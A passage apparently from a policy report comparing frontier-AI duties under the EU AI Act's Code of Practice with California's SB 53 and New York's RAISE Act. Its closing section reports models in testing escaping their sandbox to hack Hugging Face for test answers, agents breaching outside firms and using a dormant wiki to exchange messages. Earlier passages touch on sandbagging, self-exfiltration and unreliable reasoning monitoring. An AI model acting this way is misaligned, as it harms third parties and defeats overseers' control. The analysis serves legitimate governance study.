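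That list is now more than a year old, and the numbers have probably grown a lot. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. The number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models, since each large developer releases several. The states' upper tier should cover even fewer companies because of the revenue test.

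### Is compute a good measure?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know a model's compute early, and it combines the model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. Tests of dangerous abilities come later and cost more, and experts disagree about what the results mean. A compute threshold also spares almost every small company from running such tests just to find out whether a law applies. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable option for now.

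Training compute tracks ability to some extent. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose compute it already knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to separate small models from huge ones, but not for outsiders to tell whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers tell them.

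Critics object that a fixed compute threshold measures how much compute a developer used, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold while mediocre ones fall above it. Newsom raised the first of these problems when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU rules address both, at least on paper, by letting regulators designate strong models below the threshold and letting developers contest the classification of weak ones above it. The states' revenue test mostly protects smaller companies from compliance costs. It does not identify dangerous models, so a developer with low revenue and a powerful model gets the lighter duties.

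The EU also faces calls to revise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Support for a revision extended beyond people who wanted lighter regulation, and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is known for his warnings about AI risk.

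The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", and the July 2026 text of Article 51 still sets it at 10^25. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from early 2026 made the review a priority for the year but ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower. A new number is therefore more likely in the short term than a better measure. If the Commission adopted the states' figure of 10^26, Llama 3.1 would lose its presumption of systemic risk. So would Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI, which Epoch AI put at 2.1 × 10^25.

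## What the EU requires before and after a frontier model is released

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties: to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its hardware. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expands this one-page article into ten commitments over 40 pages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

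Suppose an American company has signed the chapter and plans to offer a new model in Europe. The model is the trillion-parameter one from the earlier worked example, which takes about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Notification and the framework

The company's first duty is to notify the European Commission. This duty arises before training begins because the company's plans already show that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold it would pass when training was about 6% complete. The Commission expects the notification to state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. If the company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

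The provider must also assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which, in the Commission's interpretation, begins with the large pre-training run. The chapter requires quick tests at "trigger points" that the company chooses and justifies. This company might test the model each time its training compute doubles beyond 10^25 FLOP, which would mean four rounds of tests before the run ends.

Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release, the company must approve a Safety and Security Framework. The framework covers the company's general approach to risk, so an established developer will usually update an existing one. It sets out the company's limits on risk, the safeguards for each level of risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model. It also states when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the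 highest risk level its models have reached. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approval.

The framework must also make clear who is responsible for what. In the chapter's model arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. A company can organise itself differently if responsibilities remain clear. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission's legal analysis of this commitment, identifies the division of responsibilities as the part that most needs clarifying and provides a checklist for it.

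At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it. The review must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them.

### The four risks every provider must assess

The chapter names four "specified systemic risks" that a signatory has to assess for every model in the upper tier:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The model could make it much easier for someone to obtain or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse. The category also includes accidents.
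- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation. Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person.

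The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include discrimination, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. The company decides which of these its model poses at a systemic level. It could conclude, with reasons, that its model poses no systemic risk to privacy, but it could not leave cyberattacks out of the assessment.

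For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, such as a criminal group with little technical skill using the model to attack hospitals. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

### Testing what the model can do

The company next gathers evidence about each risk. Some comes from outside the model, such as records of past incidents or the abilities of competing products, and the rest comes from tests. The chapter lets the company choose its testing methods, such as a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. But the tests must be "at least state-of-the-art" and reproducible, and some must be open-ended so that testers can discover unexpected abilities.

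A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the chapter requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. If the hospital attackers could fine-tune the model and connect it to hacking tools, the testers need comparable methods. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly during a test. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

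Testers must also test the model with tools and software that match those customers are likely to use with it. This matters for AI agents, which can do more than a chatbot built on the same model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the chapter's list of risk sources corresponds closely to the problems agents raise, including collusion with other AI systems.

Even under these rules, testers make choices that affect the results. Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. When a model refuses a dangerous task, testers cannot tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. The chapter supports that caution, since it calls on engineers to look for refusals that produce "artificially lowered capability estimates", but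 it does not specify how to score a refusal.

Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number, so two companies could describe the same risk in ways that are hard to compare.

### When outsiders must test the model

The chapter requires qualified outsiders, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and they should get the access, information and time they need. Article 55 itself does not mention independent evaluators.

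A signatory can do without them in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might meet this test, but the new trillion-parameter model probably would not, because companies generally build such models to outperform their predecessors.

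The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment. However, a model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also qualify if the company knows enough about it and there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company can therefore use an old model that never went through the chapter's process to exempt a new one from outside testing.

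The other exception applies when the company searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. The chapter suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. The company can then go ahead without outside testing, but it must treat the gap as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter most for nuclear or biological risks, because few independent testers are likely to have the expertise and security arrangements needed.

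The company chooses its evaluators and explains the choice to the AI Office. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Leaving out a particular institute does not in itself breach the chapter, as long as other qualified evaluators test the model or an exception applies.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

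The company now has to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. For other risks, the company can use a different kind of limit if tiers are unsuitable.

Suppose the company's second cyber tier begins when a model can complete half of a set of simulated network attacks without human help. Its new model completes 42%. The company thinks its testers may have missed up to ten percentage points of the model's ability, so it adds a ten-point safety margin, treats the result as 52% and applies the second tier's safeguards. The chapter requires such a margin to account for imperfect tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail, but it does not specify its size.

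A company may still release a model that reaches a tier if it concludes that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards its framework requires for that tier in place. It must also judge whether all the risks together are acceptable, which is harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks often lack explicit criteria for combining risks, and that researchers have done little work on which methods would suit frontier AI.

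Under the chapter, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Because the rule also covers development, a poor result halfway through training could require the company to pause the run. How strict the rule is depends heavily on the limits the company set earlier, since they determine which results count as unacceptable.

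### Safeguards and security for the weights

The company chooses its own safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour. The chapter's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and giving vetted customers access first. The chosen safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as rewording a forbidden request until the model complies.

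Those safeguards are of little use if someone steals the weights, since a thief can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing. The chapter is more specific about security. The company must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The European Commission's text describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial equipment for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company.

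This is a minimum. The chapter does not expressly require protection against a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more. But the company must also consider "other expected threat actors" in view of its models' abilities, so a company that expects a state to target its weights should include that state in its security goal.

The chapter lists security measures, many of them for weights that the company has not released. The company should keep a register of every stored copy, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and check those permissions at least every six months. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The definition of an insider includes AI models, so the measures also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

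A signatory does not have to apply these protections to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As open models improve, the Code will therefore stop requiring the protections for more of the older closed models. The commitment also ends when the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

### The model report

The company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and identify conditions that would invalidate this reasoning. It must also describe how the company ran and scored its evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so officials can check whether the company interpreted the results reasonably.

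In the report, the company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. It attaches any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If it chose not to use outside evaluators, it explains why.

Companies must give the AI Office all of this without redactions, except those required by a national security law that binds them. The chapter doesn't limit this exception to the laws of EU countries, which matters for American developers because they could have to remove details of evaluations that involve classified information about weapons.

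The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risks. Officials may therefore first read the complete evidence after customers in Europe have started using the model.

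### After the release

The company must keep watching for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. It can collect user feedback, offer rewards for reporting flaws, or study usage data in ways that protect privacy. If it runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model there too. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, by deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

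At this stage, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter does not set the number, so the company decides it. The company must also let evaluators see the models' written reasoning where available. These duties do not apply if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company publishes its criteria for selecting applicants and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

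The company updates the model report whenever it has good reason to think its original justification no longer holds. If, for example, it gives the model new tools that greatly increase its abilities, it has to complete a new assessment and update the report before customers get the change. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

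### Duties on all GPAI providers

The company also has the four duties in Article 53, which apply to GPAI models generally. The first is to prepare technical documentation on matters such as the model's architecture, training, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Code's Transparency chapter includes a standard form for this information.

The second is a set of documents for companies that build products on the model. The provider must supply these without waiting for a regulator to ask. They cover the model's purpose, the software and hardware it needs, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its training data. A hospital software company, for instance, needs such details to understand the model's limitations and meet its own duties under the Act.

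The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. The Code's Copyright chapter offers a way to meet this duty, but according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the chapter's measures do not affect compliance with copyright law itself, so an author who believes a signatory infringed her copyright can still sue. The fourth duty is to publish a summary of the training content.

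### What the public sees

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of training compute | Within two weeks | List of models with systemic risk, without trade secrets |
| Safety and Security Framework | Full text within five business days of approval | Summary, if necessary |
| Model report | Full text, normally by release | Summary, if necessary |
| Technical documentation and detailed evaluation records | On request | No duty to publish |
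| Training-content summary | Published text | Published text |

Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't need to publish a summary of the model report for a model that is similarly safe or safer. Most of the information required by the chapter goes to the regulator, so outsiders may be unable to check whether a company's reasons for releasing a model were good.

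Companies can publish more than this. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted six companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks under earlier voluntary commitments but had not done so, including Mistral AI, a signatory to the Code.

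### Should companies set their own risk limits?

The main objection to the EU's approach is that companies set the limits that the regulator then enforces. The chapter sets deadlines, the four risks that companies must assess and the contents of the reports, but it doesn't set a common level at which a cyber or biological risk becomes unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for requiring measurable tiers and thresholds while giving companies too little guidance on turning them into an effective system.

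Companies' limits differ. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the AI company Magic ties its safeguards to scores on ability tests, while another developer sorts its systems into "low risk", "risk identified" and "high risk". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave company frameworks low scores against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were deliberately ambitious, and the assessment predates the Commission's enforcement powers, so it does not show how good companies' current frameworks are.

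Martino Lena argues that companies also make important judgments without presenting them as judgments. In her second example from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's own alignment, or tendency to behave as intended. Better science might improve the monitoring, but someone would still have to decide how much unreliability is acceptable.

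A company has to justify its limits as well as write them down, both in the framework and in the model report, where it applies them to a particular model. The AI Office can reject the reasoning and demand changes, and the Commission can restrict or recall a model if necessary. The office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

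The existing rules also cover more of Martino Lena's examples than her criticism suggests. Signatories must explain in their model reports how they scored their evaluations, which would include the decision to count refusals as successes. They must also report major changes in the risks, and one of the chapter's examples is a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read. The AI Office should therefore learn about both of OpenAI's choices, even if the public does not.

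Comparing companies is harder. If one developer sets a much weaker limit on biological risk than its competitors, officials can use the competitors' frameworks to challenge it. If every developer uses a different scale, officials may struggle to tell which limit is weakest. If all the limits are weak, comparison won't help, and the Commission would have to show from the general wording of Article 55 that the whole industry was accepting too much risk.

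Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards unrealistic in such a fast-moving field, so she does not want regulators to set the limits themselves. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where companies have to make value judgments. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and why, so officials could see which companies were consistent outliers. She wants this in the next revision of the Code.

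## What California and New York require, and how it differs from the EU

Suppose the company from the European example releases the same trillion-parameter model in the United States. With revenue of $2 billion a year, it is a large frontier developer in California and, from January 2027, in New York. Its customers are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a business that only uses, hosts or builds on another company's model falls outside New York's definition, which matches California's.

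Unlike the EU, neither state requires the company to give notice of the training run.

### The published framework

The company's main duty in California is to publish a frontier framework and follow it. The section of SB 53 reproduced by Public.Law lists ten subjects the framework must cover. Four concern the models: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outsiders to check both, and the review before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. Another four concern the company: its internal governance, its response to critical safety incidents, its security for unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from internal use. The other two are how the company draws on national and international standards and when it will update the framework.

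SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but does not require any particular approach. In the European example, the model scored 42% on simulated network attacks and reached the tier that begins at 50% only because of a ten-point safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice requires some margin, but SB 53 does not, so a company whose framework had no margin could leave the same model in the lower tier and still comply with California law.

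The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so new terms could apply for up to a month before the public sees them.

### The transparency report

The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

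Every frontier developer must provide a basic report that lists the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The report would fit on one page and does not cover how dangerous the model is.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. The statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be, so the company might publish the 42% score or only its conclusion that the cyber risk was acceptable. It can put everything in its system card, the technical document that frontier developers commonly publish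 with a new model.

### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover a press interview in which an executive denies a biological risk that the company's own tests had found. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

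A developer can redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It does not have to send that text to the state. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued for a broader exemption in a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They said companies should not have to disclose confidential information at all, rather than having to justify each redaction.

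SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, according to the full text from AGORA. New York's Act has no such clause.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate. The danger can come from any of the company's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26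 FLOP.

If the employee sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award her legal fees if she wins.

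Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can report anonymously. They must update the employee each month on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

The weak point is the definition of a covered employee. An engineer who works on products and comes across a hidden test result may not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors, so the Act doesn't protect outside testers and auditors, although they may see some of the most worrying evidence. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong, since the Act gives covered staff real legal advantages, and other employees can still report violations under California's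 general whistleblower law. The business groups opposed special rules for AI companies because that general law already existed. But it mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous model may not break any law.

| Duty in California | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluation and other steps |
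| Honesty | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No misleading statements about following the framework |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| Employees | No retaliation; notice of their rights | Anonymous reporting channel |

### What New York adds

The amended RAISE Act repeats most of this list, including the division between large and other developers. But California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A vague framework that satisfies California might therefore fall short in New York.

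New York's main addition is a disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, main address, New York offices and three people officials can contact.

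It must also identify its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years. If the company is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. A startup would have to name its main venture capital backers, while a subsidiary of a listed company would usually name only its parent. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

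Of the two states, only New York requires a large developer to register before it can operate. This falls just short of a licence, because the Act does not expressly allow the office to turn away a company that has filed a complete statement and paid. The statement also contains nothing about the safety of a model.

The office's power to make rules may prove more important. The office can add reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they will promote safety and transparency. The Act suggests, for example, requiring developers to send the office their frameworks, or to provide information after a critical safety incident. New York could therefore start collecting frameworks without another vote in the legislature. The office probably cannot set a maximum level of risk or order a particular safeguard, because the Act contains no such duty for it to implement.

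California's officials have less discretion over which developers the law covers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust this by regulation, but the legislature replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

New York's Act does not protect whistleblowers. An earlier version did, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, calls the removal a missed opportunity. Employees in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking and of serious dangers to public safety.

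### The laws compared, duty by duty

The EU column covers a provider that has signed the Safety and Security chapter and whose model has systemic risk, while the state columns cover a large frontier developer.

| Duty | EU | California | New York | Which asks more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess four named risks and any others identified, with state-of-the-art tests | Describe a method for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it | As California, but "in detail" | EU |
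| Required mitigation | Reduce systemic risks; proceed only if they are acceptable | Apply the safeguards promised in the framework | As California | EU |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional; disclose its extent | As California | EU |
| Reports to the regulator | Unredacted framework, model reports, serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, internal-use summaries | As California, plus the disclosure statement | EU |
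| Public disclosure | Summaries of safety documents if necessary; summary of training content | Framework, and a transparency report for each new model | As California | The states on safety; the EU on training data |
| Weight security | Stop defined types of attacker, using listed measures or equivalents | Describe security for unreleased weights and follow it | As California | EU |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblowing directive; basic measures in the Code | Protection for risk staff; anonymous channel | None in the Act | California for staff there; the EU for staff in Europe |

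The states require more public disclosure about safety than the EU does. In California and New York, a company must publish its safety framework, apart from redactions, and some account of its risk assessments with every new model. In the EU, it might not have to publish anything about a particular model's dangers. But only the EU requires a public summary of the training content.

The AI Office receives far more information than either state. California and New York officials can read the published versions, as anyone can. The main thing they receive beyond those is regular, confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

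The laws also differ on mitigation. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to reduce systemic risks, regardless of the commitments in its own policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to keep the commitments in its framework, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no statutory duty to reduce it. The company could be required to act only if it had committed to do so in its framework.

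It is less clear that the EU requires outside evaluation, because that requirement comes from the Code and not from the Act. A company that refuses to sign the Code could argue that internal testing is adequate. CSIS reports that companies objected that the Code went further than the Act on this point, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, said companies should not "grade their own homework". American legislators had the same argument, and both California and New York dropped the outside reviews that drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act had required. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, a frontier law enacted in 2026.

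How the whistleblower protections compare depends on where people work. CSIS considers the EU whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act, quite strict. But an American developer's safety staff are mostly in the United States, and it is doubtful that they could use a European country's law against their employer. For most of them, SB 53 is probably the more useful protection.

### The case for a disclosure law

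Supporters of SB 53 base their case on how little legislators know. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues on carrying out the law, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report's answer is to let companies design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence behind it, and use what the state learns to write better laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also treats disclosure as a source of information on which to base future policy. The Carnegie report is not a detached assessment of this approach, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group whose advice SB 53 follows and now works at Anthropic.

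Frameworks can also change faster than statutes. If every new model passes a biology test that once separated safe models from dangerous ones, a developer can replace the test in its framework within weeks, while a legislature might need a year to replace one written into law. For this reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

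Complying takes little extra work for companies that already publish this kind of material. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had already adopted. It argued that the law would still matter because competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and a legal duty on all of them removes the advantage of doing so. This is a good argument for making existing practices compulsory, but it doesn't establish that those practices are good enough.

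Publication also lets outsiders check developers' compliance at no cost to the state. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex because both the framework and the model's safety report were public. If OpenAI had given these documents only to a regulator, the accusation would have depended on an official noticing the problem and deciding to pursue it.

### The case that it leaves safety to the company

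Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but objects to making it the national standard. One of its complaints is that nobody systematically checks whether companies follow their frameworks. Enforcement depends on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, so it may reach only flagrant cases. In support, the advocacy group quotes the governor's own experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", and cited the tobacco industry, which misled the public about the evidence on smoking. The report also called for independent verification, which the legislature left out.

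The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. In its view, a company could publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The committee's analysis partly supports this reading, since it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But the Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document with no protocols would hardly meet that definition. A company would therefore probably have to do something to comply, though very little would be enough.

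The flexibility that supporters praise also lets a company drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of the document with a justification. SB 53 does not require a good justification. Companies in Europe also write their own limits, but the AI Office can reject their reasoning and demand changes. This power matters more than who drafts the document, because it lets someone outside the company overrule its judgment about safety.

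In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and offered it only to vetted organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS approves of the decision but notes that no authority could have compelled it, and that a different company might have released the model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that posed unreasonable risks. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended that version as the better template for Congress, but amendments removed the duty.

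The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Singer and colleagues also want better evaluation of models and fuller reporting of serious incidents, and write that more should follow SB 53. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough". Much of the disagreement is about timing. If dangerous abilities develop slowly, a state has time to collect evidence before setting standards, but the OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026 made slow development harder to assume.

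### Whether anyone is complying

On 10 August 2026, at a legislative hearing on the OpenAI incident, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which examined the bill before it passed.

Her remark is not evidence that a company broke the law. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework and a transparency report, but it is much harder to check whether its engineers ran the promised tests or whether a summary reflects the results fairly. The Act does not assign any agency to check these things. Outsiders also cannot use the reports that companies send to the state, because those are exempt from public records requests.

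None of the official responses that Mission Local reported answered her directly. The Office of Emergency Services explained why the hack did not have to be reported. A spokesperson for Newsom replied to wider criticism by pointing out that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it was designed to allow updates as threats changed.

California has since begun to consider closer checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a guide for people working on AI safety, describes two new state laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. On 18 September 2026, Newsom also ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside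 AI companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. These were due on 16 November, but the state had not published them when Moses wrote the guide at about that date. In October, legislators questioned AI executives at another hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

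## Models still in testing: the incidents of summer 2026 under each law

The OpenAI hack that California legislators examined in August 2026 happened during an internal test. Anthropic and Google later disclosed similar incidents. Many duties in the three laws apply at or after a model's release, so these cases raise the question of what duties a company has when an unreleased model causes damage.

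### What happened

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face stopped the attack several days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The company had been measuring their hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off. The models left the isolated test environment without being told to and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

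OpenAI identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another as more capable and not yet released. It later said in a technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and published the results on 30 July, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

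More cases came out in September, two of them from before the Hugging Face hack. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. They also used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, which suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files (*OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, The Brussels Times, 2026). OpenAI said its agents had gone there only for harmless tasks and public information. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

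| Developer | Outside systems | Who made it public |
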